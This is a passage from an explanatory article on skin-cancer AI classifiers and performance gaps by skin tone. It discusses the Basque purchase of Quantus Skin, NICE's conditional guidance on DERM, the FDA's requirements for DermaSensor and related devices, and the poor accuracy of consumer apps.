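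| Lesions that are harder to judge from a photograph | Add dermoscopy, the lesion's history or an examination in person | Cost and delay |
| Body sites missing from the training data | Exclude those sites | The patients who most need help don't get it |
| Too few cancers to know | Restrict unsupervised use and monitor results | Patients use the product before anyone knows how well it works |

Recalibration and a new threshold are cheap, but neither improves the ranking of lesions. Only better training or better information can do that.

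In *Health Disparities in Skin Cancer Prevention in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Adamson lists ways to get more training examples. Developers could oversample lesions on darker skin or edit images to imitate darker skin, though editing has the problems described earlier. He also mentions building a separate model for darker skin, but favors this less.

For rare cancers, collecting enough images locally may not be feasible. In *Mole or cancer?*, an investigation by the Spanish news organization Civio, a dermatologist at a Seville hospital says the hospital sees two or three acral melanomas a year and would need about 50 years to collect enough cases. His team excluded acral lesions from its research model and advises against using it on them. That advice is honest, but a hospital that follows it needs another quick route to diagnosis for those patients.

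Equalizing can also make the better-served group worse off, which researchers call leveling down. Jones and Glocker cite work by Mittelstadt and colleagues showing that some fairness methods do this. In the example above, a clinic could equalize sensitivity by raising the cut-off on lighter skin until the classifier found only 42% of cancers there too. With 1,000 cancers among 10,000 lesions on lighter skin, it would miss about 420 more cancers than before. It would raise fewer false alarms on lighter skin but find no more cancers on darker skin. An auditor should therefore report each group's results before and after a remedy, because the gap alone would make this one look like a success.

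### The Basque Country's purchase of Quantus Skin

In 2022, the Basque health service, Osakidetza, awarded a €1.6 million contract for medical imaging software to Transmural Biotech, which belongs to the Spanish insurer Asisa. Civio reports that the contract required a sensitivity and specificity of at least 85%. Osakidetza chose two products, including Quantus Skin, which would help family doctors decide how urgently to refer a lesion.

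The published results fall short of the contract's requirements. Martin-Gonzalez, Azcarraga and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy of a Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Network System for Melanoma Diagnosis*, tested the software on 232 images from a Madrid hospital and found a sensitivity of 69.1% and a specificity of 80.2%. The software caught 38 of 55 melanomas, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (56% to 80%) is entirely below the required 85%. Moving the threshold wouldn't have been enough, because a classifier that meets both targets would normally have a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, and this one had 0.813.

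All the patients in the study had white skin, including those whose images the researchers used to retrain the software. The researchers list not testing by skin color as one of the study's main limitations. Only one of the 55 melanomas was on a foot and none was on a hand, and the study excluded melanomas under the nails. We therefore have no direct evidence that Quantus Skin does worse on darker skin, and no evidence that it works there.

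Martin-Gonzalez and colleagues rejected a lower threshold that raised sensitivity to 78.2% but cut specificity to 76.3%, because the extra false alarms would lengthen waiting lists and raise costs. On their own images, it would have caught five more melanomas and flagged seven more benign moles. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile in primary care depends on the base rate of melanoma. If 6% of lesions were melanomas, each extra melanoma caught would bring about seven more benign referrals, a lower ratio than the NHS already accepts. If 1% were, it would bring about 43.

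Two dermatologists who spoke to Civio thought the researchers had their priorities backwards. Josep Malvehy, who directs a skin cancer unit in Barcelona, said he would expect a sensitivity of at least 92% to 94% for melanoma. Rosa Taberner argued for accepting more false alarms from a screening tool to avoid missing cancers.

The company's chief executive, David Fernández Rodríguez, blamed the poor results on photographs that didn't follow the instructions, and said that cropping them properly had improved reliability. That may be right, but dermatologists took the photographs in the Madrid study, and family doctors are unlikely to take better ones. He also cited the software's negative predictive value. At a 1% base rate, that would be 99.6%, but labelling every lesion harmless would give 99%.

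On skin color, he told Civio that he was supplying "a tool, with its limitations" and didn't want to discuss ethnic minorities. According to the Basque government's register of algorithms, the software needs no measures to promote equality. Yet more than 60,000 people from the Maghreb and sub-Saharan Africa and nearly 164,000 from Latin America live in the region.

The Seville dermatologist, speaking about training in general, gave Civio a better argument for the company's side. He said that if 90% of a hospital's patients have white skin, developers should train mainly on white skin because prevalence matters. This makes sense for average accuracy, but it doesn't justify using the software on the other 10% without testing it on skin like theirs. Osakidetza said in 2025 that it was still testing Quantus Skin and would decide based on the results.

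### What British regulators require

NICE took a more cautious approach to DERM, a classifier already in use at some British hospitals. Its August 2024 draft, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, found that only about 3% of the data came from people with black or brown skin. The final guidance of May 2025 allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while its maker collects more evidence. During that time, the NHS may use DERM to discharge some patients from the urgent pathway without a doctor's review, but a health professional should review the lesions of people with black or brown skin.

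The committee knew that skin cancer is rare in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups and treated this as a reason for caution. These groups account for fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses, so there is little evidence about them. The committee also noted that later diagnosis leads to poorer outcomes. DERM's maker told the committee that doctors wrongly send a third of high-risk skin cancers to routine waiting lists of up to 12 months, and that this happens more often to Black and Asian patients.

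The company's own data showed no missed cancers in people with skin types V and VI. How reassuring that is depends on how many cancers there were. With 20, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. NHS England accepts in *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* that DERM's performance looks similar in these groups, but recommends the review because these groups make up so few of the cases so far.

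The review works like a lower referral threshold for one group, with a doctor making the extra referrals. At two hospitals, reviewing doctors overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges, so patients with darker skin may get only about half as many quick all-clears. One estimate in NICE's guidance is that a review raises sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, but the gain may be smaller on darker skin if doctors are less accurate there too. The guidance isn't binding. *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, by the manufacturer Skin Analytics, says hospitals can consider the recommendations locally, though the company's system can automatically route patients with skin types V and VI to a review.

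NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists accuracy in skin types V and VI as essential evidence. Without it, the committee can't recommend DERM for routine use. NICE originally said that researchers should ideally measure skin tone with spectrophotometry, which records the light that skin reflects. In its revised list of data to collect, NICE asks for the Fitzpatrick type or another validated scale, which is easier for clinics but less accurate.

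Three years may not be long enough to detect a fall in DERM's sensitivity in Black and Asian patients. NHS England counts more than 650,000 urgent referrals a year, so if 6% are cancers, there are about 39,000. If 0.5% of those are in Black and Asian patients and DERM can assess three-quarters of them, that leaves at most about 150 a year across England. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 97% to 90% would take about 145 cancers. To reach that number, DERM would have to assess roughly a third of the country's eligible lesions throughout the three years, and more if we count only patients with skin types V and VI.

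### What US regulators require

The FDA allowed DermaSensor to go on sale in January 2024 but required further post-release testing in patients from demographic groups representative of the US population, according to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*.

OncoTherapy Network's *FDA Clears Non-Invasive AI Device for Skin Cancer Detection* reports that the device's sensitivity across all three main skin cancers was 96% for skin types I to III and 92% for types IV to VI. The 92% figure is based on 48 cancers, and most of the patients with types IV to VI were white. There is even less evidence on whether the device helps doctors. In one study reported by Innolitics, seeing the device's result lowered primary care doctors' sensitivity for melanoma on type IV skin from 72.7% to 57.8%, but the study included only two melanomas on type IV skin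 and none on type VI.

At a 2022 meeting, an FDA advisory panel unanimously supported including all skin types in studies. It allowed for products to go on sale before the data were complete, but worried that companies would then lose the motivation to collect data from darker-skinned patients.

The FDA's March 2026 order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026), set broader rules for related devices that help dermatologists assess suspicious lesions. Manufacturers must test the devices across skin types and body sites and analyze the results by subgroup. Labels must describe the patients in the training data and name any groups for whom the device may not work as expected. The FDA also requires monitoring after release, unless it decides that the pre-release evidence is sufficient. The order moved these devices into a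 class with a lighter approval process, although most of the advisory panel thought that more information was needed first.

Some panel members wanted the FDA to list bias between populations as a risk in its own right. The agency instead counted it under false negatives and false positives. This is reasonable as long as companies report those errors separately for each group. The order also requires a sensitivity of at least 90% for the cancers most likely to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure. An overall minimum gives a small group little protection. If 5% of the cancers were on darker skin, a device could find 92% of cancers on lighter skin and 60% on darker skin and still pass, with 90.4% overall. The subgroup analysis could reveal the gap only if the study included enough cancers on darker skin.

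### Consumer apps

People who use a phone app at home may have no doctor to catch its mistakes. A Northwestern Medicine study, published on December 1, 2026, tested ten skin cancer apps on photographs of lesions from nearly 200 patients. None met the accuracy benchmarks for both recognizing suspicious lesions and ruling out benign ones, according to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). One app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas, so it would pass a test of equal sensitivity across skin tones because its sensitivity was zero for everyone.

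The ABC News report gives no results by skin tone. Even if half of the 20 melanomas had been on darker skin, ten in each group would be too few to detect anything but a very large gap. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of reviews, covers two earlier reviews of self-screening apps, from 2018 and 2020, and neither discussed skin tone. In the 2020 review, sensitivity ranged from 0% to 97%.
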